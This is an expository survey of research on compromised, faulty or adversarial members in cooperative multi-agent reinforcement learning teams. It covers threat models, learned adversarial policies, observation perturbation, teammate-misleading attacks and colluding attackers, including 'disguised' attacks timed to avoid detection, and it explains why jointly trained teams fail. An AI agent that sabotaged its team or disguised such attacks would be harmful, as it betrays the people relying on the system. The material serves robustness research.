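# Compromised or Adversarial Members in Cooperative Multi-Agent Teams

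## Cooperative teams and the ways a member can go wrong

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (cooperative MARL) trains several artificial agents by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. Engineers have tried it on traffic lights, voltage control in power grids and robot swarms. Each agent learns a policy, a rule that picks its next action from what it has observed, while its teammates learn theirs. Once the team is deployed, a teammate may break down, fall under an attacker's control or turn out to pursue another goal. The others then depend on a member that no longer acts as it did in training. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and distributed computing study how much damage such a member can do and how far the rest of the team can limit it.

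In a small battle in the video game StarCraft II, two Stalkers and three Zealots, each controlled by its own trained agent, fight an identical group controlled by the game's scripted program. The trained team wins 99.8% of its games. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) gave one Stalker a new policy, trained to lower the team's reward, and left the other four units unchanged. The team then won none of 500 games. The Stalker could not shoot its own side, because the agents can target only enemies. It left the group at the start, stayed hidden until the others were nearly beaten, and then walked towards the enemy and died. Most of the harm came from its absence, since the team still won only about 1% of its games when a simpler policy kept the Stalker hidden for the whole battle.

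Here the Stalker is the compromised agent, meaning the member that is faulty, hijacked or hostile. The four units that still follow their learned policies are its honest teammates. The literature has no standard term for either. Lin and colleagues call the compromised Stalker the "victim", while *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) uses "victim" for an honest agent that receives false messages. "Adversary" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the outside attacker or the agent that the attacker controls.

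### How a team learns

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, build it from eight parts: a set $\mathcal{N}$ of $N$ agents, a set $\mathcal{S}$ of states the world can be in, a set $\mathcal{O}$ of possible observations, a set $\mathcal{A}$ of joint actions, an observation function $O$, a transition function $\mathcal{P}$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. At time $t$ the function $O$ gives agent $i$ an observation $o_t^i$, which usually covers only part of the state $s_t$. The agent adds it to its history $H_t^i = [o_0^i, a_0^i, \ldots, o_t^i]$ and draws an action $a_t^i$ from its policy $\pi^i(\cdot \mid H_t^i)$. All the agents' actions together make up the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$.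 The transition function $\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ gives the probability of each next state, and every agent receives the same reward $r_t = R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The team looks for the joint policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

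The shared reward is a strong assumption. If each agent has its own reward function, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats the Dec-POMDP as the case in which those functions are identical. A shared reward also makes learning difficult, because agents can't tell from the team's reward alone whose actions produced it. And because all the agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing.

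The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's history. After training, each agent acts on its own history alone. Two algorithms of this kind, QMIX and MAPPO, appear throughout the research on compromised agents.

QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out in full, gives each agent a neural network that scores its available actions. Call the score $Q_i$. A mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into $Q_{tot}$, an estimate of the discounted reward that the team will collect from then on. Training adjusts all the networks together to shrink the squared gap between $Q_{tot}$ and a target: the reward just received plus the discounted value of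 the best joint action at the next step. The mixing network has non-negative weights, which other networks compute from the full state, so that

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

A higher score for one agent's action can therefore never lower the estimate for the team. If every agent simply takes its own highest-scoring action, the result is also the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$, and the agents can do without the mixing network after training. The price is that QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. Suppose two agents each choose A or B and earn 2 for A and A, 8 for B and B, and 1 for a mismatch. A is the better reply to A, B is the better reply to B, and no fixed ranking of one agent's actions captures both. (QMIX still finds the 8 in this example.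 Its estimates for the other outcomes are what suffer.)

MAPPO, or multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the policies directly. An "actor" network turns an agent's observation into a probability for each action, and a "critic" network estimates from the full state how much reward the team should expect. After a batch of games the algorithm compares what followed each action with what the critic expected. The difference is the advantage $A$, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. For each action it maximises

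$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clipping removes any gain from pushing $\rho$ far from 1, so that one batch cannot change a policy drastically. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, advise keeping $\epsilon$ under 0.2, and they let interchangeable agents share one actor and one critic. On the battle of two Stalkers and three Zealots their MAPPO teams reached a median win rate of 100%, against 95.3% for QMIX.

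In these systems, only the mixing network and the critic take the whole state as input, and both are used only during training. When a teammate goes wrong in deployment, each honest agent can rely only on its own partial observations.

### The test environments

The five-unit battle is a map called 2s3z from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 small battles with up to 27 learning agents. The team earns reward for damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for victory. A unit sees to a radius of nine and shoots to a radius of six. It observes the position, health and last action of any teammate in view, and *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a successor benchmark, notes that units cannot communicate explicitly at test time. Rashid and colleagues note that a teammate that is far away looks exactly like a dead one. This makes a deserter harder to spot. Good play depends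 on focus fire, in which several units shoot the same enemy until it dies and then move on to the next.

Level-Based Foraging is simpler. Agents move on a grid and collect randomly scattered food, and in the strictly cooperative version they can collect a piece only if all of them act on it at the same time. The Multi-Particle Environments put particles in a two-dimensional box, and Yu and colleagues use three of the cooperative tasks. In Spread, the agents must together cover all the landmarks. In Comm, a speaker tells a listener which landmark to go to, and in Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's destination. Agents can't succeed at the last two tasks without honest communication, so these tasks are natural tests for false messages.

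Traffic-signal control is closer to real-world use. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) run it in the traffic simulator SUMO, with real traffic data and episodes of about 1,000 steps.

### Threat models

A threat model states what an attacker or a fault can do to the team. Papers make different assumptions about what is corrupted, how the compromised agent then behaves, how many agents are affected, and who knows what. Two results can therefore seem contradictory just because they use different threat models.

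Corruption can enter through an agent's actions, its observations or the messages between agents. For actions, Li and colleagues give each agent a hidden type, 0 for cooperative and 1 for adversarial. When the type is 1, the attacker's action replaces the agent's own, and the altered joint action determines the next state and the shared reward. An observation attack leaves the policy in place and feeds it false data. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a compromised agent's observation, with size $\|\delta\|_p$ at most $\epsilon$, and leaves the other agents' inputs unchanged. Message attacks often have no limit on how much a message can change. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning*, for example, lets the attacker rewrite a limited number of messages arbitrarily.

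False observations can harm a team almost as much as direct control of an agent, even though the agent still runs its own policy. In a Dec-POMDP, $\mathcal{P}$ and $R$ depend on the state and the joint action, not on what anyone observes, so a false observation harms the team only if it changes what the agent does. An equally well-informed attacker with direct control could make the agent take the same actions, and so could do at least as much harm. On 2s3z, Lin and colleagues cut the team's reward of 20 by 10.65 when they controlled the Stalker's actions, and by 10.62 when they changed only its observations. (They had access to the Stalker's network, which a real attacker may lack.) False messages work in the same way, except that they become part of another agent's input, so the agent that ends up acting badly is an honest one.

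A compromised agent may stop acting. In the strictly cooperative version of Level-Based Foraging, no food can be collected without every agent, so one stopped agent ends all collection. A compromised agent may also act at random, as after a software error. On 2s3z, a Stalker acting at random was enough to reduce the win rate to 3.4%. A self-interested agent has its own reward function and harms the team only where its reward conflicts with the team's. The worst case is an agent whose policy minimises $J$. Li and colleagues prove that a most harmful policy exists against any fixed team, and their proof also shows how to search for it. If the honest teammates' policies do not change, they can be treated as part of the compromised agent's environment, so finding the worst policy becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem. In practice, learning only approximates this policy, so a measured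 "worst case" is a lower bound on the possible harm.

The term "Byzantine", borrowed from distributed computing, covers this whole range. A Byzantine agent may take any action, including the worst possible one, while appearing to function, and its teammates do not know which member it is.

Most studies of learned teams consider a single compromised agent. Li and colleagues let the attacker pick one agent at the start of an episode and keep it until the end, and they describe several or intermittent attackers as straightforward extensions. The notation extends easily, but it is less clear that the defence does, since two compromised agents can coordinate and the honest agents have many more combinations to tell apart. Methods from distributed computing are instead designed to tolerate a stated number $f$ of compromised members.

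The degree of control also varies. In their study of robustness and resilience, Li and colleagues disturb either one agent or all of them, and they model a corrupted action policy as the mixture $\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi$, where $\hat{\pi}$ is the disturbing policy. For a single agent they set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so the agent still follows its own policy 80% of the time. This is a much easier test than the one the StarCraft team failed.

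The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rank attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the policy's weights, while a black-box attacker lacks them and usually trains a substitute policy, either in the original training environment or by imitating recorded observations and actions. They add two weaker attackers, one that can read and alter observations but never learns which actions the agents took, and one that can only inject disturbances blindly, as someone who spoofs GPS signals might. Both try to make the agents disagree. If small perturbations lead each StarCraft unit to see a different enemy as the weakest, the units stop concentrating their fire on one target, though each has chosen sensibly given what it saw. Because the perturbations are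 spread over the whole team, there is no single bad member to find.

Defenders usually have more information and more freedom to adapt during training than afterwards. In the threat model of Li and colleagues, they can use the full state and all agents' information during training. At test time, each honest agent has only its own observations, does not know its teammates' types and cannot change its policy during the attack, so the attacker chooses its strategy after the team's policies are fixed.

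### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is how much performance a team keeps during a disturbance, and resilience is its ability to stabilise and resume operation afterwards. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a city's power grid. The grid should run steadily through sensor noise, voltage fluctuations and local changes in demand. An earthquake or a major short circuit may still black out much of it, and it then needs resilience to recover.

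Formally, let $\mathcal{U}$ be a distribution over disturbances $u$ and $\rho_0$ the distribution of ordinary starting states. Write $V_u^{\pi}(s_0)$ for the discounted reward that a team with joint policy $\pi$ can expect from the starting state $s_0$ while $u$ acts on it. Robustness is the average of that value:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_u^{\pi}(s_0)\big], \qquad u \sim \mathcal{U},\ s_0 \sim \rho_0 .$$

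The disturbance acts throughout. For resilience it acts only beforehand, and leaves the team at time $t_u$ in some disturbed state $s_u$, drawn from a distribution $\rho_u$. If $V^{\pi}(s_u)$ is the discounted reward that the team can expect from then on, with nothing disturbing it any more, resilience is

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(s_u)\big], \qquad u \sim \mathcal{U},\ s_u \sim \rho_u .$$

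A team can have either property without the other. Some policies recover from almost any starting state but lack the fine control to work under constant noise. Others work reliably under noise but fail from states that were rare in training. When an agent is compromised, which property to measure depends on how long the problem lasts. A Stalker under hostile control for the whole battle tests only robustness, while a robot that freezes for ten seconds and restarts tests both properties.

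Both quantities are total rewards, not losses relative to an undisturbed team, so a team that cooperates better to begin with can score higher on both even if it loses more reward when disturbed. They are also averages over $\mathcal{U}$, so a team may score well across many disturbances and still lose every game to one particular adversary.

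## Attacks through one agent's actions

The honest teammates' policies stay fixed after deployment, so for an attacker who controls one member, the teammates' choices are part of the environment's dynamics. The attacker can therefore use any standard single-agent algorithm to search for that member's most harmful behaviour.

Write $c$ for the compromised agent and $-c$ for its honest teammates together. In state $s$, with histories $H^{-c}$, the teammates take the actions $\mathbf{a}^{-c}$ with probability $\pi^{-c}(\mathbf{a}^{-c} \mid H^{-c})$. Averaging over those actions gives the probability that the compromised agent's action $a^c$ leads to the next state $s'$:

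$$\tilde{\mathcal{P}}(s' \mid s, H^{-c}, a^c) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}^{-c}} \pi^{-c}(\mathbf{a}^{-c} \mid H^{-c})\, \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, a^c, \mathbf{a}^{-c}).$$

The only free choice here is $a^c$. The attacker wants the policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi^c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^c, \mathbf{a}_t^{-c})\right], \qquad \mathbf{a}_t^{-c} \sim \pi^{-c}(\cdot \mid H_t^{-c}).$$

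The attacker chooses one agent's policy to minimise the team's own objective $J$. In practice, it runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the team's reward with the sign reversed. It needs a simulator in which the team can play many games and a way to measure the reward, but not the honest agents' network weights.

The teammates' histories $H^{-c}$ complicate the attacker's problem because they are part of the environment's state but hidden from the compromised agent. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) shows when these histories matter. In its model, the compromised agents see the team's planned joint action and then overwrite their own part of it. If the team's policy depends only on the current state and time step, the attacker gains nothing from memory or randomness, because some deterministic rule based on the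 time step, the state and the planned action does as much harm as any other. If the team's policy depends on the past, the worst attack may have to depend on it too, since two histories can end in the same state and still lead the honest agents to act differently later. This second case applies to most QMIX agents, which usually have recurrent networks that carry memory from step to step.

### One Stalker out of five

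Lin and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to study attacks on teams trained to cooperate. They trained the hostile Stalker with a deep Q-network, a single-agent method that learns a score for each action, and compared it with ways of choosing bad actions that take less computation. Each row below covers 500 games on 2s3z.

| How the Stalker chooses its actions | Average team reward | Team win rate |
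|---|---|---|
| Its normal policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action with the lowest $Q_{tot}$ | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| The action it scores lowest itself | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| Learned adversarial policy | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned policy, restricted to easily induced actions | 9.35 | 0% |

(The paper's abstract gives the normal win rate as 98.9%.)

The attacks in the two rows below random play reuse the team's own networks without further training. $Q_{tot}$ estimates the reward of the whole team, but its lowest value may not identify the most damaging action. The mixing network learns on the assumption that every agent will keep choosing its best action, so its estimates become unreliable as soon as one agent stops doing so. Both attacks lower the team's reward by only about half a point more than random play does, and a learned attack lowers it by roughly another point. The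 team never won, so the remaining 9.4 points include no victory bonus and come from the damage and kills that the four honest units still managed.

The last row shows the attack on observations, which did almost as much harm as direct control. The learned policy first selects an action for the Stalker, and the attacker then changes the Stalker's observation until the Stalker's own network picks that action. Some actions are hard to induce because the network scores them far below its highest-scoring action. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a second policy with a penalty on the square of this gap in scores. In the best version of the attack, the changes to the 96 observed features, each between −1 and 1, added up to 8.33 on average.

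The choice of target action mattered most when the attacker could make only small changes. At the smallest fixed step size, the team still won 83% of its games when the attacker aimed for the actions of the learned policy, but only 2% when it aimed for the action that the Stalker scored lowest. Adding the penalty lowered the first figure only to 81%. The learned policy's actions were more harmful, but aiming for them made the weaker attack because the attacker could seldom get the Stalker to take them. Pushing the observation towards any wrong action, rather than a chosen one, left the team with 28.7% of its wins. This was far less damaging than random play, which shows that many wrong actions are harmless.

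The result for random play is harder to interpret. A Stalker that acts at random already lowers the team's 99.8% win rate by 96 percentage points, so the learned attack can do little further damage. The four honest units may be fragile and unable to adjust to a useless partner. Alternatively, because 2s3z is an even fight between identical groups, a team that loses one of its five units may be beaten however well the rest play. Running the same battle without the Stalker, or with it standing idle, once with the original team and once with four units trained for that situation, would separate these explanations, but Lin and colleagues do not report this comparison. If the specially trained four also lost nearly every game, a win rate of 0% would mostly reflect being outnumbered. The policy that kept the Stalker hidden comes closest to removing it from the battle, but it doesn't show what four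 well-prepared units could have achieved.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, supply something like the missing comparison, though for breakdowns and not for attacks. In their simplest test, two agents on a 10-by-10 grid have 20 steps to touch two buttons. When one of them freezes, the healthy agent of a QMIX team touches the nearer button and then wanders about. An agent that met such failures in training goes on to touch the second button as well. One agent can therefore do the whole job, and the QMIX team fails for want of preparation. (Each agent observes only its own position, so the healthy one never learns that its partner has stopped.)

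They also built StarCraft battles in which the team is stronger than it needs to be, such as eight Marines against five Zealots, so that losing one member should not by itself decide the outcome. In one replay of a Marines battle, a Marine acting at random disrupted a neighbour, which then stopped acting sensibly too. The replay is only an illustration, but it suggests that the team may lose some of the honest agents' contribution as well as the compromised agent's.

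### Misleading the teammates

An attacker can aim for this second kind of harm directly. Lin and colleagues noticed that their Stalker sometimes lured teammates away, although its training did not specifically reward luring. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built an attack around this idea in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*. Their attacker cannot read the honest agents' networks, alter what those agents observe or choose which member to control. It sees the full state while it trains in simulation, but afterwards it sees only the compromised agent's observations.

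Adversarial Minority Influence, or AMI, gives the compromised agent extra reward for changing what its teammates do. The obvious measure of influence is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two quantities are the compromised agent's current action and the next action of an honest teammate $j$:

$$I(a_t^c;\, a_{t+1}^j \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t^{-c}) = H(a_{t+1}^j \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t^{-c}) - H(a_{t+1}^j \mid s_t, a_t^c, \mathbf{a}_t^{-c}).$$

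In this formula, $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, not a history. The attacker can't look up its teammates' action probabilities, so it trains a network to predict them from recorded play.

Mutual information is a poor measure for an attacker to maximize. It rises when the teammate's next action is easier to predict from the compromised agent's action. Only the compromised agent's policy can change, so the easiest way to raise mutual information is for that agent to adapt to its teammates. It then earns a high score but does little damage. Li and colleagues call the team's effect on the compromised agent "majority influence" and drop that term. The term they keep, "minority influence", averages over the compromised agent's possible actions, so the agent can no longer score by matching what its teammates were already going to do.

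Maximising that remaining entropy would only make the teammates' next actions as unpredictable as possible, and random actions are seldom the worst ones. AMI therefore replaces randomness with a target. A second learning agent, the "targeted adversarial oracle", sees the full state during training and proposes an action $\tau_j$ for each honest teammate. It learns from the same reward as the attacker, so it comes to propose actions that harm the team and that the compromised agent can actually bring about. In games with a fixed list of actions, the compromised agent's reward becomes

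$$r_t^{\text{AMI}} = r_t^{\text{adv}} - \lambda \sum_{j} \big\| \bar{p}_j - e(\tau_j) \big\|_1 .$$

The first part, $r_t^{\text{adv}}$, is the ordinary reward for harming the team. The distribution $\bar{p}_j$ is the prediction for teammate $j$'s next action, averaged over the compromised agent's policy. The distribution $e(\tau_j)$ puts all the probability on the target action. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the total reward depends on influence. After training, the compromised agent acts without the oracle.

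The extra term is still an imperfect measure of influence. A teammate may have taken the target action anyway, in which case the compromised agent is rewarded for something it didn't cause. Whether the term helps has to be tested experimentally.

Li and colleagues attacked teams trained with MAPPO on 12 simulated tasks. Six were StarCraft battles, and in the other six, each agent controls some of the joints of a single running robot. AMI did more damage than four earlier attacks on 10 of the 12 tasks. Tests on one battle and one running task showed that both changes to mutual information contributed. Restoring the dropped term made the attack on the running robot weaker than one with no influence term. The best weight on the influence term, $\lambda$, was 0.1 in the battle and 1 on the running task, and larger values did worse.

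In replays of a battle of ten Marines against eleven, the compromised Marine drew some of the others off the direct route, so the team reached the enemy in two groups. The first group faced the enemy's full fire while the second was still walking. The survivors then shot at different targets instead of focusing their fire. The compromised Marine finally walked up to the enemy and died.

The attack also worked, to a limited extent, on physical robots. Ten small wheeled e-puck2 robots started scattered around an indoor arena and had to gather in one place. Both the team's policies and the attacker's came from simulation and stayed fixed on the real robots. Over ten runs per method, AMI's average reward was 5.43 higher than the best earlier attack's, a statistically significant difference. Under the earlier attacks, the hostile robot drove off and the other nine gathered as usual, whereas under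 AMI one honest robot followed the hostile one.

That is a modest effect on a team of ten. The attacker's reward was the distance between all the robots, including the hostile one, so an attacker could score by driving away. The only evidence that the hostile robot misled a teammate is the robot that followed it, and ten runs are too few to say how reliably this happens. Still, Li and colleagues describe it as the first real-world test of an adversarial policy, and a policy learned entirely in simulation did change a physical teammate's behavior.

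### Several compromised agents

An attacker who controls more than one member can have them cooperate. *CAMA* (Niu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared coordinated attacks by compromised agents with independent attacks. It placed two, three or four compromised agents in StarCraft teams whose other members ran a frozen MAPPO policy.

In the simplest version, which Niu and colleagues call "collective", the compromised agents pool their observations. At every step, a Transformer, a neural network that relates the items in a sequence to one another, combines these observations into a shared summary, and each agent acts on its own observation and the summary. In principle, sharing information cannot make the best possible attack weaker, because an agent can always ignore the summary. Niu and colleagues prove this, but the proof concerns the best policies that exist and doesn't guarantee that training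 will find them.

Each cell in the table gives the attackers' average reward, first for the best of five earlier attacks without sharing and then for the collective attack. The letters in the map names stand for unit types, so 8m is a team of eight Marines.

| Map | Two compromised | Three compromised | Four compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s6z against 1c3s5z | 16.39 → 17.31 | 18.28 → 18.70 | 18.24 → 19.41 |
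| 1c3s5z | 16.02 → 17.05 | 17.43 → 18.17 | 18.59 → 18.87 |
| 8m | 13.29 → 13.68 | 15.49 → 15.58 | 16.86 → 17.07 |
| MMM | 15.51 → 15.66 | 17.75 → 18.01 | 19.14 → 19.16 |

Sharing helped in all 12 cases, by between 0.1% and 6.4%. It helped most on the two maps that mix a Colossus with Stalkers and Zealots. On 8m and MMM the gain never exceeded 3%, and some of the differences there are smaller than the variation between training runs. On every map, going from two compromised agents to three raised the reward of the best independent attack by more than sharing added for two. On 8m, for example, the third agent added 2.20 points and sharing added 0.39. This is not surprising, since each further compromised agent also removes a fighter from the honest side.

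In a test on the first map, averaging the attackers' observations worked better than not sharing them but worse than combining them with the Transformer. Niu and colleagues report the attackers' reward but not win rates, so it's unclear how many more battles the team lost because of the collusion. With four of the eight agents compromised on 8m, the team may already have been losing most battles without it.

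Two further versions give up some damage to make the attack harder to detect. In the "disguised" version, the compromised agents follow their normal policy except when a network predicts that attacking together is worthwhile. In the "spied" version, each compromised agent decides separately whether to attack, and those that do not attack keep passing on what they see. With two compromised agents on MMM, the attackers' reward fell only from 15.66 to 15.27 (disguised) and 15.16 (spied), while the average battle grew from 55 steps to 75 and 127. Timing accounts for part of this success, since attacking about as often but at random moments earned less reward in tests on two other maps. Researchers also train teams against coordinated attacks, such as the Wolfpack attack, as a defence.

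### Stronger attacks may exist

A learned attack gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, and the experiments themselves contain signs of a gap. AMI beat an attack that simply minimised the team's performance on most of the 12 tasks, though both were judged by the same reward. If the simpler attack had found the most harmful policy, nothing could have beaten it. On the two tasks where AMI was not the best, AMI must have missed the worst case itself. A similar sign appears in the results of Niu and colleagues. On their first map, independent AMI attackers earned 18.28 with three compromised agents and 17.64 with four. A fourth compromised agent could have kept to its normal policy and left the attack as it was, so the best attack with four should be at least as strong. Niu and colleagues suspect that the four got in each other's way. (The result for four also varied a good deal between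 training runs.)

Attacks on the original StarCraft battle have also improved. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives false observations to one Stalker in a QMIX team on 2s3z, and reports a larger loss of reward than an earlier method it calls FGSMLW. The name matches one of the combinations Lin and colleagues tried, which lowered the team's reward by 8.36, while their best attack lowered it by 10.62. The comparison may therefore not show an improvement over their best attack.

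Watching a team under one attack, even for a long time, does not always reveal how it would perform under a worse one. Sun and Wang define the "response gap" as the difference between the reward a team earns under the attack it actually meets and the reward it would earn under the worst attack. The gap is never negative, and they prove that no learning method can always determine it from observed play. For example, suppose an honest agent chooses A or B, one of which is safe, but the team doesn't know which. A compromised agent chooses 0 or 1. The team earns 1 unless the compromised agent chooses 1 and the honest agent chooses the unsafe option, in which case it earns nothing. If the attacker always chooses 0, the team earns full reward in every game but learns nothing about which option is safe, so it may still be relying on the wrong one after a million games.

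The proof allows for any attacker, including one that deliberately hides its abilities. If the attacker always responds to the team's current policy in the most damaging way possible, the gap is zero and the difficulty disappears. A tester who trains an attack is aiming for that response, but cannot tell from the games alone how close the attack has come to it.

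## Why jointly trained teams fail when one member deviates

A team with a compromised member unavoidably loses whatever that member would have contributed, because the honest teammates cannot replace it. The team may lose more if the honest teammates respond badly, but this additional loss is avoidable because a better policy could have prevented it. Attack experiments usually report only the total loss, which is why the StarCraft team's 0% win rate was hard to interpret.

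Suppose three agents earn 10 points by carrying a heavy object together. Two agents cannot move it and earn 0 if they try, while an agent working alone earns 2. If one agent idles, the team earns 0 if the other two keep trying to carry the object, but 4 if they each work alone. The team therefore loses at least 6 points when one agent idles, and another 4 if the others don't adapt.

The theory of Sun and Wang supplies the terms for a general version. For a given set of compromised members, let $W(\pi)$ be the reward that the policy $\pi$ guarantees whatever those members do. Let $v^*$, the "optimal security value", be the highest guarantee that any policy achieves. The total loss then splits in two:

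$$J(\pi) - W(\pi) = \underbrace{\big(J(\pi) - v^*\big)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\big(v^* - W(\pi)\big)}_{\text{avoidable}}.$$

For the carrying team, $J(\pi)$ is 10, $W(\pi)$ is 0 and $v^*$ is 4. Sun and Wang call the avoidable part, summed over many games, "security regret".

How much of the team's loss is unavoidable depends on how well the other agents can replace the missing member. *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) studies a team that loses an agent and keeps its old policy, in a model where each agent's capability has a fixed weight. In the linear version of that model, an agent is redundant if its capability equals the weighted average of the others'. With equal weights and capabilities of 4, 2 and 3, the team could in principle do without the third agent, since 3 is the average of 4 and 2. By contrast, in the strictly cooperative version of Level-Based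 Foraging that Andam and colleagues used, the whole loss is unavoidable if one agent stops.

StarCraft battles lie in between. In their Bayesian-game paper, Li and colleagues used a map on which four Marines fight three, so losing one still leaves an even fight. An oracle defender, a comparison team that knows which member is compromised, came close to the maximum reward of 20, so nearly all the reward that less prepared teams lost on that map was avoidable.

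Some "avoidable" loss can be avoided only with the oracle's knowledge, which an ordinary team lacks. Suppose the three carriers must choose once, without knowing whether one of them will idle, and the chance of that is $p$. Always carrying earns $10(1-p)$ on average. Always working alone earns 6 if everyone works and 4 if one idles, or $6-2p$ on average. Carrying is better whenever $p$ is below one half, so a team that fails completely when a member idles may still have made the best choice available to it. Agents that can watch and react can do better. Over ten rounds with an idler, a team that carries once, sees that the object has not moved and then splits up earns 36 points, compared with 40 for an oracle. It also loses nothing when all three are honest.

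Sun and Wang prove that a team can learn to avoid such losses without ever identifying the compromised members. The bound on their method's avoidable loss, averaged over $K$ games, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, apart from the response gap that no method can remove. But the method needs a central controller that keeps learning after deployment, and the bound grows with the square root of the number of joint actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. The teams in most attack experiments have fixed policies, so they can respond to a bad teammate only in ways they learned beforehand.

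### Partners that never fail in training

Lin and colleagues hypothesized that the cooperation that makes a team strong also makes it more vulnerable to one member's failure, but they did not compare their team with agents trained separately. Later work has looked at more specific causes, and the one with the best evidence is that honest agents never meet a deviating partner in training.

In Zhao and colleagues' two-button task, training with breakdowns was enough to make the healthy agent do both jobs. Their StarCraft experiments test the same idea on a larger scale. At the start of each game, every agent had a fixed chance of crashing, and a crashed agent acted at random for the whole game. Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary QMIX teams with teams trained with crashes, at a rate that rose when the team did well and fell when it did badly. The table gives average win rates over five training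 runs, first for ordinary QMIX, then for the crash-trained team.

| Battle | 1% chance of a crash per agent | 10% chance of a crash per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 67.0% → 88.6% | 56.9% → 79.2% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 85.3% → 88.0% | 43.6% → 51.7% |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 94.1% → 94.2% | 71.6% → 81.1% |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 88.6% → 93.9% | 68.6% → 71.3% |

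Crash training helped in every case, but not always because the team coped better with crashes. With three Stalkers and a 1% crash rate, only about 3% of games contain a crash, so coping better with crashes can explain at most three points of the 21.6-point gain. Most of the gain must come from better play in games without crashes. The Marines battle is the cleanest comparison because the two teams were level when crashes were rare, and the crash-trained team was 9.5 points ahead at the 10% rate, where about 57% of games contain at least one crash. In the last battle, the 2.7-point gain at the higher rate is well within the variation between runs.

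Replays of that last battle suggest why normal training leaves teams unprepared. Eight healthy Stalkers can win just by attacking, and that is all the QMIX team learned to do. With fewer working Stalkers, a better plan is for some to lure the Zealots away while the rest focus their fire on the enemy Stalkers. Zhao and colleagues argue that once an easy strategy wins, little in training pushes the algorithm to find another. This is their interpretation of the replays, though it fits the two-button result.

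The kind of deviating partner that agents train with also matters. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained cooperative agents alongside defectors that try to take more than their share, then measured how much a newly trained defector could exploit them (a lower score is better for the team). Agents trained with defectors of fixed behaviour scored between 1.8 and 2.2. Agents trained with defectors that learned and adapted scored about 1.2 to 1.5, whether there was one such defector, a population of four or a growing league. Training with fixed defectors evidently does not prepare agents well enough for a new one that behaves differently.

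### Value estimates that assume good play

QMIX has a more specific weakness because its training target values the next step as if every agent will choose its best action. The target includes the discounted value of the best joint action at that step, $\gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(s_{t+1}, \mathbf{a}')$. Suppose the three carriers must first walk to the object and then lift it. The target for walking is $10\gamma$, because the best joint action at the next step is for all three to lift. If one member idles half the time, the true value is only $5\gamma$. Agents explore during training by taking random actions, so the team will have seen failed lifts. Those failures lower the estimate for a lift with one agent idle, but not the estimate for walking to the object, because the walking target uses only the value of the best joint action.

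The mixing network adds a second error because it cannot represent a best action that depends on what teammates do at the same moment. If an agent scores lifting above working alone, $Q_{tot}$ must rank the two the same way even when one partner lifts and the other idles, although lifting then earns 0 and working alone earns 2. An agent that has already seen its partner idle can avoid this error, since its scores depend on its history. It will learn to do so only if such histories occur often enough in training, which lacks deviating partners.

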